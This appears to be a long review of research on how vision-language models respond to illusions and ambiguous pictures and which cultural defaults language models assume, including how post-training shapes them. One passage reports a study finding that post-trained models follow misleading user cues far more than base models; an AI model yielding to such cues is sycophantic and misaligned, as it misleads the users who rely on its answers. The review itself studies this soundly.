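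Training a model on people's judgments can make it answer as though it sees an illusion. In a 2021 study described by Yang and colleagues, Kubota and others trained image networks to match human responses to illusions. The networks came close to the human judgments and sometimes exaggerated the effect.

But a memorised rule does not account for all of Watanabe's results either. The Ponzo illusion is about as famous as the Müller-Lyer, yet Sonnet's choices of side on it followed no consistent direction. One possible reason is that Watanabe's drawings produced only a weak illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues dropped their own Ponzo figure after only 29% of the people they tested saw the lines as different. Watanabe took the expected direction of each illusion from the literature and did not test his drawings on people.

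Watanabe's results and VI-Probe's both show that a familiar figure can trigger an answer that the picture does not support. On questions of physical fact, GPT-5 did badly with VI-Probe's changed figures, while the Claude 5.5 models made almost no mistakes with Watanabe's illusions. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two lines or circles in Watanabe's illusions were always equal, and a model that recalled "they are really the same" would have got every one right. GPT-5 also did well on VI-Probe's standard figures.

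Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images. The models noticed these in 77% to 100% of cases, so they could see differences of that size. This doesn't show whether they would notice the same difference between two circles in a full Ebbinghaus figure, where every model in VI-Probe had trouble. His program could draw such figures with little extra work.

### New duck-rabbits

An ambiguous picture has no correct answer for a model to recall from textbooks, but the model may still have learned that people call a certain drawing a duck. None of the five LLaVA models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested recognised the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked for a general description. The team generated 50 new pictures to further reduce the risk of recall. Each looks like one animal in one position and like the other after a quarter turn.

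They rotated each picture a little at a time and recorded the probability of bird and rabbit words at the start of the answer. For all five models, the duck was more likely when the classic drawing was upright, but a slight turn made the rabbit more likely. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures also switched between bird and rabbit at some angle, much as they do for people. A picture of a duck beside a rabbit did not switch, so rotation was not simply making one word more likely than the other.

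Hints in the question shifted the answers too. The hint "It starts with 'r'" had a stronger effect than hints about meaning, such as that the animal lives on land. The earlier test suggested that these hints act mostly through text processing. Rotating the picture had a more visual effect. As it turned, the balance between the image patches supporting a bird and those supporting a rabbit changed roughly in step with the answer. When the researchers deleted the internal signals from the patches for one animal, the probability of that animal's name fell almost to zero, which is good evidence that the answers depended on the picture.

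Like people, the models usually reported only one animal. In the representative model, answers that named more than one animal had only about 10% of the probability, even at the angle where the two readings were about equally likely. When the image showed a duck and a rabbit side by side, such answers had at least 98%.

The models may do this because they treat the ambiguous picture as one object. They answered "one" when asked how many objects it contained. Takatsuki and colleagues copied internal signals produced by the picture with two animals into the processing of the ambiguous one. A few of these signals made the model more likely both to count two objects and to name a second animal. This makes the resemblance to people less impressive, because people also switch between the readings over time. The experiment could not test for switching because the models process a fixed image only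 once.

### The same pictures, different preferences

The LLaVA models all use the same vision encoder, so it is hard to tell how much language contributes to a preference. An older study, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), tested 12 models from several families on 29 ambiguous pictures, including several versions of the duck-rabbit and of the Rubin vase, which can also be seen as two faces in profile.

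Some versions of the model BLIP-2 were trained on the same pictures and captions but contained different language models, and they had almost opposite preferences on some kinds of picture. The training images cannot explain this difference, so it probably came from what the language models had learned from text. Changing the wording of the question also affected the answers more than changing the picture's brightness or tint did. Most models still had similar preferences when the tint was so strong that the picture became a blank field of one colour.

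Panagopoulou and colleagues compared the models with three people and found little agreement. They note that all three were students at an American institution and warn that people with other backgrounds might see the pictures differently.

### Whose descriptions a model repeats

A model that answers from recorded descriptions repeats the reading of the people who wrote them. This matters a great deal for pictures like the Coffer pattern, in which nearly all the Himba villagers saw circles first, whereas Norcia writes that first-time viewers "invariably" miss them. A Scientific American column about the pattern gives readers' likely reaction as "Circles? What on earth are you talking about?" Training on these texts would favor the answer "rectangles" and provide no basis for predicting what a Himba villager would say.

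The Namibian results are now online too, so the model might still describe the villagers' answers if the question mentioned the villagers. Similarly, a model that gives 911 as the default emergency number may give 999 when asked about London.

Nobody appears to have tested a vision-language model on the Coffer pattern, or compared any model's answers to illusions with those of people like the Himba. Studies of models trained in different languages, such as *See It from My Perspective* (2024) and *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025), use other kinds of picture. *Mathematics Behind Coffer Illusion* analyses the pattern with mathematical filters that stand in for neurons early in the visual system, and derives a condition under which these filters favour rectangles. This offers an explanation for why people usually see rectangles first. If the same filters describe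 everyone's early vision, something else must explain why the villagers did not see them first.

To fill the gap, researchers could write a program that redraws the Coffer pattern in many versions, from ones that strongly favour rectangles to ones that strongly favour circles. Controls would contain only one of the two shapes. They would show the images in the same way to people in Britain, a Namibian town and Himba villages, and give the same images to the models. Each person and model would say what shapes each image contained, then whether it contained any others.

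For each group and each model, the researchers would find the version of the picture at which half of the first answers were circles. A model that answers from the picture should switch from rectangles to circles somewhere in the series, and the researchers could compare that point with each group's. If a model is instead repeating the usual description, it should keep answering rectangles as long as the picture resembles the famous one, perhaps even when it contains only circles.

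The Ebbinghaus figure would allow a more exact comparison, because de Fockert and colleagues measured the size of the illusion in both English and Himba adults. Imagine two cards, each with a 19 mm circle among small circles and a slightly larger circle among large ones. Given the matching sizes they found (20.06 mm for the English and 19.30 mm for the Himba), the expected answers to which circle looks larger are:

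| Viewer or model | 19 mm against 19.6 mm | 19 mm against 21 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Average English adult | 19 mm | 21 mm |
| Average Himba adult | 19.6 mm | 21 mm |
| Model that recalls which circle "looks bigger" | 19 mm | 19 mm |

The two groups of people answer differently on the first card, and a model that was recalling the illusion would answer differently from both groups on the second. A model that matched the English participants on both cards would have an illusion about as large as theirs, but it could have learned this from photographs or from many human judgments about circles.

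## Which culture language models assume when the prompt names none

The correct answer to "When does the tax year end?" is different in London and New York, much as the Coffer pattern can be seen as circles or rectangles. Researchers can test how a model fills in the missing country by adding a clue to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes and whether the new answer is correct.

Miao and colleagues tested models with short chats about a picture, each ending in a question such as what a thermometer reads or what a chair costs. In the simplest version, the user asks only that question. When the researchers asked models to guess this user's country, the models most often said they couldn't tell. The most common guess was the United States, even though the models preferred metric units alongside dollar prices. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose dollars every time.

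### One home country or several defaults

These results don't fit the idea that a model answers every question as a person from one particular country would. Canada could explain the mix of metric units and dollars, since Canadians use both and the study counted a plain "$" as American, but the models did not usually guess Canada.

A looser version of the idea is harder to rule out. If a model assigns a 40% probability to the United States and 15% each to China, India, Japan and Brazil, metric units are the most likely, at 60%, as 230 volts was in the earlier example. But the dollar is the most likely currency, at 40%, because the other four countries each have their own. A single set of assumptions about the user would explain all three results.

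Miao and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer, so their data can't rule this out. A researcher with access to the probabilities could test it. Of the study's ten countries, only the United States uses Fahrenheit, so if every answer reflects the same assumptions, a model should give Fahrenheit about the same probability as it gives the United States.

Comparisons between topics are better evidence that models have separate defaults for different topics. Mor-Lan and colleagues put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages. In the languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. The excess was 23 to 30 percentage points for questions about government, infrastructure and language, but 7 points for leisure and culture. If the models were making one assumption about the user's country, the excess should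 have been more even across topics.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, found something similar in creative writing. They asked one of Google's Gemini models for metaphors about five concepts, sometimes naming a country and sometimes not. With no country named, its metaphors for death were closer in meaning to its American ones than to its Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Its metaphors for family showed no significant lean, and those for success were closer to its Japanese ones. This small study tested only one model and compared its metaphors only with each other, not with what people in those countries say.

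Miao and colleagues also tested how models use words with no official definition, such as whether they call 6 pm "afternoon" or "evening". If a model already assumes an American user, adding "I am from the United States" should change few of its answers. Adding that sentence changed 3.8% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, more than naming any other country did (the average was 2.6%). The margin of error for a single country was about 4 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

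Describing a model's defaults for currency or tax is therefore safer than calling the model American. Defaults on different topics often point to the same part of the world, however, and *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that models default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures.

### The same legal question in English and Chinese

Errors about units are usually easy to notice, but errors about law may not be. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave English and Mandarin versions to seven models, some American and some Chinese. They did this with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer:

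60 prompts × 2 languages × 7 models × 3 settings = 2,520 answers

A bilingual annotator read every answer and recorded which country's rules it assumed. A second person labelled 150 of them independently and agreed 83% of the time. Combining the results for all seven models gives these shares:

| Rules the answer assumed | English, no instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, one answer only |
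|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53% |
| Another single country or region | 1% | 16% | under 1% | 1% |
| Several countries | 46% | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |
| None in particular | 25% | 8% | 35% | 43% |

In English, the models usually avoided choosing a country unless they were instructed to give a single answer. With that instruction, three quarters of their answers assumed the United States. In Chinese, half of the answers assumed China without the instruction, and adding it hardly changed that share. Researchers who look only at ordinary English answers will therefore miss much of the American default, but if they always require a single answer, they will overestimate how often users encounter it.

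The difference between the languages is partly reasonable. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, while English speakers are spread over many countries, so a Chinese prompt is better evidence of the writer's country than an English one. The Chinese prompts also used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script was another clue to the country.

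Wang and Suresh are concerned about people for whom this evidence is misleading. An immigrant may ask about their new country's pension system in their first language and get a fluent answer about their old country's system. Someone who doesn't yet know the new system is also less likely to notice the mistake.

Changing the language of a question usually changes the main answer, but models often add an American one. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that American answers kept appearing in other languages, but their results look different mainly because they counted every mention. When asked in Korean about "my international phone code", the model gave Korea's code along with those of the United States and Japan. In 17.5% of replies, the model added an American answer to a correct local one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a French question about the signing of "the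 constitution" got the date for the American constitution.

### A map of values

Questions about values have no official answer, so researchers compare models' answers with people's answers to surveys. Yan Tao and colleagues set out a widely used method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave five models ten questions from international surveys, on topics such as happiness, trust and respect for authority, and placed the answers on a map that positions countries by their values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values (security) to "self-expression" values (personal freedom and tolerance). The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

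Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with five models that anyone can download. When the prompt named no country, all five were close together on the map, towards the self-expression end. Their average distance from the countries' positions was 2.2 to 3.2 map units. Adding "You are a citizen of" and a country's name reduced it to between 1.0 and 2.0. The team then used software to search for better wording and tested the results on countries left out of the search. The best version did better than the simple sentence for four of the five models, but still left them 0.8 to 1.5 units away.

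When prompts name no country, the position of the models' cluster on the map is better evidence of a Western lean than its average distance from all countries. A model that gives one set of answers occupies one point on the map, and no point can be close to both Jordan and the United States. Even a model in the exact middle would be far from many countries, so some of the improvement from naming a country would occur whatever the model's default was.

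The survey format also differs from ordinary use, since the models had to rate their own happiness with a single number and no explanation. Tao and colleagues advise caution in generalising from survey answers to other uses of language models.

### Advice for people in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, studied personal advice, which people do ask chatbots for. He wrote ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage without affection and a manager who has made a bad decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each one. Two other models then scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

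The design separates the language of the prompt from a sentence naming the user's country, such as "I am from India":

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

When the prompt named a country, the language made almost no difference on average, because Claude and Gemini shifted in opposite directions. Claude's advice was about 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. The top left figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 30 answers and the scoring models were told that the user was American.

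Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with World Values Survey data and concluded that it was too individualist by 0.76 points on average. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey data, at −0.43, which he attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

These gaps are hard to trust because the study converts survey answers to the same scale in a way that probably stretched the differences between countries. On the question about divorce, Nigeria scores exactly 1.00 and Japan exactly 5.00. The paper explains these scores as the ends of the original answer scale, but that would require every respondent in Nigeria to have chosen one extreme answer and every respondent in Japan the other.

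Another, simpler explanation for the Japanese result is that the models gave users in every country similar advice, which requires no stereotype about Japan. The advice scored about 3.8 on average. A model that scored 3.8 for every country would be 1.9 points above Nigeria's survey value and 0.3 below Japan's, which is close to what the study found. However, the models did adapt in some cases, such as for Indian users, whose advice scored about 3.0.

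One result holds despite the problem with the survey scale, because the dilemmas about a manager, a doctor and a parent's choice of degree are all compared with the same survey question. Advice about the manager was more deferential than the survey suggested, while advice about the other two was more individualist, so the difference must come from the advice. The default again changes with the subject. The deference may have less to do with culture than it seems, though, since the manager dilemma mentions that speaking up could seriously damage the user's career.

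### How different the models think societies are

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, removed the ambiguity by naming the society. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations, for example laughing at a funeral. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

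The researchers measured two things for each behaviour in each situation. One was how widely the estimates varied, compared with the survey:

ratio = (spread of the model's estimates across societies) / (spread of the survey averages across societies)

The other measure was the correlation between estimates and survey averages, which shows whether the model's estimates are higher for societies where a behaviour is more acceptable. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5 has a ratio of only 0.5 but a correlation of 1. If it instead estimates 1, 0 and −1, the ratio is 1 but the correlation is −1, because the order is reversed.

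The models did poorly on both measures. Their average ratios were between 0.43 and 0.49, so they made societies look less than half as different as they are. Their average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33. All four models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

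Stretching the models' estimates to the full range without improving their correlation would make them less accurate. A forecaster who knows little about individual societies should keep every estimate near the average. To minimize squared error, the ratio should equal the correlation, so a model with a correlation of 0.3 should have a ratio of 0.3. The models' ratios were already higher than their correlations. The more basic problem is therefore that the models don't know, or don't use, enough about particular societies.

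One weakness of the survey is that about 70% of participants in the average society were students. But the students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped.

Prompting the models in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies, correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates varied more, though still less than the survey responses. In a further test with four societies, the extra variation matched the real differences better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia offered an especially clear comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

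*The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports more favorable results for local languages. It compared about 80 models on questions that do and don't depend on local culture, in English and in the languages of 13 places. Models often did worse overall in the local language, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the local language nearly always gave better access to local knowledge. The small gains that Eriksson and colleagues found could therefore reflect better access partly offset by weaker command of the language. Still, a language spoken in many countries doesn't identify which one the user means.

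### Three faults that look alike

A user in Germany who gets an American answer can't tell what went wrong, and the possible causes need different remedies.

The model may be able to give the German answer but have assumed the wrong country by default. If so, naming the country in the prompt should fix the error.

Alternatively, the model may have too little information about how countries differ. Naming the country then doesn't help much, as Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms, and neither does asking users where they live. The model needs better information, or a better way to retrieve it.

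A model may also recognise where the user is from but fail to use this in its answer. Miao and colleagues gave models clues such as a phone number in the French format or a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The models named the country correctly about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added, even though the prompt told them to suit the user's cultural background. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the largest models closed most or all of this gap.

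Models can also ignore the language of the chat as a clue. Miao and colleagues translated chats about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-32B easily inferred the country from the language, but when it had no other clues, it still gave prices in dollars 29% of the time. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues measure a related failure in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025). They compare how often a model gives the correct local answer when an English prompt names the context with how often it does so when the prompt is in the local language without naming the context. They call the difference the "explicit–implicit localization gap".

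Miao and colleagues want models to make more use of clues about the user's background, while Wang and Suresh want them to rely less on language. These aims are compatible because the right country depends on the question. A French engineer working in Chicago may want temperatures in Celsius but needs to know about American taxes.

### The case for a stated default

Some default is unavoidable. A price needs a currency, and a chatbot that asked every user for their country before answering would soon become annoying. Whether to ask depends on the stakes. A model should ask when

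(chance of assuming the wrong country) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (cost of asking)

If a model has a 30% chance of assuming the wrong country, it is worth asking the user which country they mean before giving the deadline for an employment claim, because someone who misses it could lose the case. Asking is rarely worthwhile for a temperature, since the user can convert 104 °F in a few seconds.

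A model can also state its assumption in the answer, as in "In the United States, the number is 911." This takes a few extra words and warns users elsewhere that the answer may not apply to them. Wang and Suresh recommend either asking for the location or stating the scope at the start of the answer. They accept that frequent questions would burden users, including newcomers who may not know the right terms.

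Miao and colleagues warn that adapting to each user's supposed culture can reinforce stereotypes and ignore people who belong to more than one culture. The results can also be narrow. When Chang and colleagues asked a model for Indian metaphors about death, 17 of the 20 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky, although the prompt had told the model to avoid clichés. A plain default that the user can change may be better than a guess about the user's culture.

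This is a good argument for facts such as phone numbers, voltages and tax rules, provided that users can change the default. They usually can, but the Llama model that Miao and colleagues tested often failed to choose the right units even when the user had stated their country. Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their questions with the country named. Among the stronger models, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

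The argument is weaker for norms and advice. "104 °F" shows which convention the model has used, but advice to put your career before your parents' wishes doesn't show which culture the model has assumed. Naming that culture could also mislead. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its US estimates. But the ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies, depending on the model. A chatbot that introduced these ratings with "In the United States, people think" would be honest about its default but would misinform the user about Americans.

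## Whether a default comes from pretraining data or from post-training

If a chatbot gives 911 as the emergency number to a user who hasn't named a country, American text may have dominated its pretraining corpus, or the examples and ratings its developers used in post-training may have favoured American answers. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the default, because another round of post-training costs far less than collecting a new corpus and pretraining again.

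Researchers use the term base model for one that has had no post-training. It predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the ideal prediction is the token's frequency in the corpus:

p(next token | text so far) = (times the token follows that text in the corpus) / (times that text appears in the corpus)

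If 911 follows "in an emergency, dial" 80% of the time in the pretraining data, an ideal model would give it a probability of 80% there. Real models only approximate this, because most long passages appear once or never and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

Corpora also mention some countries far more than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo-2, an open language model, and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. A base model trained on such text should therefore have strong defaults before post-training.

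### Tracing dinners to documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced individual answers to their likely sources. They used OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the same family, because anyone can search its pretraining corpus. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear, and collected 300 completions per culture.

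For each food or garment, the team looked for documents that mentioned it close to the culture's name and did not mostly discuss other cultures. They then calculated a score:

score = (documents that link the item to the culture) / (all documents that mention the item)

Li and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised the link if one culture's score was far higher than the others'. Biryani met this criterion, but roast turkey did not.

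The model produced more memorised foods for cultures that more documents mentioned (a rank correlation of 0.67). For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised item. The model sometimes gave an item from a better-documented neighbouring culture, such as kimonos for Koreans. Mostly it gave generic items, such as chicken or jeans. Items that it gave for at least half the cultures made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Nearly all of these generic garments appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

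Post-training cannot explain these results, because the model had not been post-trained. But the prompts named a culture, so the study tested what the model had learned about each culture, not which one it defaults to when a prompt names none.

Frequency in the corpus also fails to explain some preferences. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western names, places and foods in sentences set in Arab culture. In Arabic, the models favoured Western items most strongly over the most frequent Arab items. The same happened in English with some very common names and places, which the paper links to words with several meanings. Adding more mentions of a culture to a corpus may therefore not be enough to correct a default.

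### Background first or object first

Studies have had mixed results on whether East Asians attend more to the background than Westerners do. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* looked for the same difference in models' descriptions of about 5,000 photographs. GPT-4o sorted the descriptions by whether they began with the background or with an object.

GPT-4o began its descriptions with the background 20% of the time in English and 29% in Japanese. VILA-JP, a model trained specifically on Japanese data, did so 17% of the time in Japanese. If training data caused the difference, VILA-JP should have begun with the background more often than GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o's English and Japanese descriptions keeps the training fixed, so it isolates the effect of the language in use.

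A further test with human captions suggests that grammar accounts for most of this effect:

| Captions | Begin with the background |
|---|---|
| English captions by people | 12% |
| The same captions, machine-translated into Japanese | 28% |
| Japanese captions by people | 27% |
| The same captions, machine-translated into English | 16% |

Translation alone made English captions look Japanese by this measure. English usually puts "a motorcycle" before "near a beach", and Japanese usually does the reverse, so word order is weak evidence of what the writer noticed. The sorting is also uncertain, since three native speakers judged 18% of a sample of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions to be background-first, while GPT-4o judged 29%.

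The content of the photographs mattered even more. For photographs taken in Japan, GPT-4o began 73% of its Japanese descriptions and 58% of its English ones with the background. The study gives little reason to think that training on Japanese data makes a model see like a Japanese viewer.

### Changing the language of pretraining

*See It from My Perspective* has a better design for this question. Ananthram and colleagues built vision-language models with the same image encoder and training pictures but different language models. One was Llama 2, trained mostly on English text, and the other was Baichuan2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Both had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

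The team tested the models on tasks that included naming household objects, answering questions about pictures and choosing the emotion that a work of art evokes. For the art, they had labels from both English and Chinese speakers. They measured bias as a ratio:

bias = (score on Western examples) / (score on East Asian examples)

A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and a ratio of 2 means that the model did twice as well on the Western examples. The results for art were:

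| Language model inside | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mostly English | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Baichuan2, English and Chinese | 1.98 | 1.16 |

Asking in Chinese reduced Llama 2's ratio by 17%. Replacing Llama 2 with Baichuan2 reduced it by 10% when the question stayed in English. If these effects combined independently, the ratio with both changes would be about 1.64, but it was 1.16. Asking in Chinese apparently lowers the ratio much more when the model was trained on enough Chinese text.

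The models' intermediate activations fit this explanation. When the researchers converted them into the nearest words, Llama 2's words were English even while it was writing Chinese. Baichuan2's words were in both languages and were closer to the reasons Chinese speakers had given for their choices.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Ananthram and colleagues used the chat versions of both language models, so the two also differed in post-training, and their corpora probably differed in more than language. A ratio can also fall because a model gets worse on Western examples. But the pictures and the image encoder were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference between the rows.

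The team also varied the language of the captions used to connect the image encoder to the language model. Adding Chinese captions brought no consistent improvement on questions with factual answers, possibly because the captions were machine-translated from English. Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, point out that a translated caption still mentions only what an English speaker chose to mention. When they had a model rewrite English captions as German or Japanese speakers would write them before translation, image search in those languages improved by up to 2.7 percentage points.

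### Chinese models with American answers

If pretraining text determines a model's values, we might expect Chinese companies' models to answer more like Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. It used a 36-statement moral questionnaire on themes such as care and loyalty, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce can be justified.

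Each model was compared with a person by how similar their patterns of ratings were, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Every model was more similar to the Americans. On the values survey the average gap was 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for Chinese-made models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese helped slightly.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found the same lean with a different survey. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of language and assigned nationality. Of the six models they tested, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came close to China by their strictest standard, when they asked it in Chinese.

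One of the three causes Haslett and colleagues suggest is shared web text. About half the text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, is in English, which could explain why American and Chinese companies end up with similar models. But Chinese developers can add a great deal of Chinese text, as Baichuan2's did, and a larger version of Baichuan2 was still one of the ten Chinese models that answered more like Americans. Perhaps the language mix affects how a model interprets pictures more than it affects stated values, or perhaps post-training overrode what the model had learned from the Chinese text.

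Distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, could also carry American values into a Chinese model. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek distilled GPT models, and a DeepSeek model has identified itself as GPT-4. But as Haslett and colleagues acknowledge, distillation doesn't explain how the original model got those values.

Companies may also use similar post-training. Developers in both countries train models to be harmless, which could lead the models to give higher ratings to statements about caring for others. These statements contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans on the moral questionnaire. Harmlessness training less obviously explains why a model would share American views on casual sex, which also contributed to the gap on the values survey.

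The surveys may exaggerate the lean. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models leaned much further than this, so the questionnaire can explain only part of their lean. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) criticises the ten-question values map more strongly. It found Western-looking answers from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese models. AceGPT-7B did not move towards Arab values, even though its developers had trained it further on Arabic text. The paper attributes the pattern mainly to the survey and how researchers give it to models. If so, we can learn little from AceGPT's result about either stage of training.

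*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), by contrast, reports that models do reflect the values of the societies whose companies built them. It suggests post-training as the more likely source, on the grounds that the web is too large and varied for developers to have skewed the corpus deliberately. But choosing how much text to include in each language, as the developers of Llama 2 and Baichuan2 did, can skew a corpus unintentionally.

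If web text is responsible for the American lean in Chinese models, their base models should already show it, whereas a lean caused by post-training should appear only after that stage. Distillation could contribute at either stage, because the pretraining corpus can also include model-written text. Haslett and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

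### How post-training can enlarge a small lean

Some comparisons of base and finished models point to post-training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites David Rozado's finding that most chatbots lean left on political tests while their base versions are fairly neutral. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a base model has not learned to answer questionnaires. If it picks options almost at random, its average will be near the middle even if its corpus had a strong lean.

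A clearer case comes from outside culture. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers in response to misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion. Base models almost never did. In the post-trained models, the internal signal associated with following the cues was three to five times as strong as in the base models. A tendency can therefore exist after pretraining but hardly affect behaviour until post-training strengthens it.

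The mathematics of a common kind of post-training shows how this can happen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict them. Its predictions serve as a reward for the chatbot, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result:

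p(answer after post-training) ∝ p(answer in the base model) × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger pressure towards high rewards. For two competing answers, the formula becomes simpler with odds:

odds after = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's odds in place of the prior odds. But the other factor measures how much the raters liked an answer rather than evidence, and their preference may have nothing to do with which country the user lives in.

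Suppose a base model gives an American answer a probability of 55% and a British one 45%, and the American answer earns 1 more unit of reward. The starting odds are 55/45, or about 1.22. At β = 2, post-training multiplies these odds by exp(2), about 7.39, which raises the American answer to about 90%. At β = 4, the multiplier is 54.6 and the American answer reaches 98.5%. Nobody has to intend this result, since the raters could all have been judging helpfulness and recognised the American answer as correct.

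A small majority of raters can have the same effect. In the standard model of preferences, if 55% of raters prefer the American answer, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.2. A base model that starts with even odds would then reach 88% at β = 10. If the raters don't favour either answer, the gap is zero and the base model's odds don't change. A strong default in a finished model can therefore be a small lean that post-training enlarged or a strong lean that it didn't change.

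### Examples teach values that nobody chose

Developers usually train the base model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through both steps. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

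The examples used to teach the model to follow instructions mattered most, even though developers don't use them to teach opinions. WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it made a small Llama model's answers on immigration neutral more often, by 38 percentage points, and almost all of that shift happened in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive instead when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant answers were supportive.

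Training on popular preference datasets then changed the models' values little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style and expressed similar values, so the reward gap in the formula is close to zero. When the team built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO) shifted the models' values substantially. Another method, which penalised departures from the starting model more effectively, still changed them very little.

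These experiments show that post-training can change the opinions a model expresses, but Bhatia and colleagues leave open how much the base models contributed. They also studied views on public controversies, so their results may not apply to facts such as emergency numbers. Each country has a correct emergency number, and a rater in London may be stricter about a wrong number than about an opinion they disagree with.

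### Opinions mixed in known proportions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the balance of opinions in the training data. They used American survey questions on which two groups' majority answers differed, comparing Democrats with Republicans as well as groups defined by education or religion. For each pair, they made 11 training sets, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

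They trained three base models (from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families) along five paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or with both in either order. The team then counted how often each model agreed with each group:

agreement with group 1 = (answers that match group 1) / (answers that match either group)

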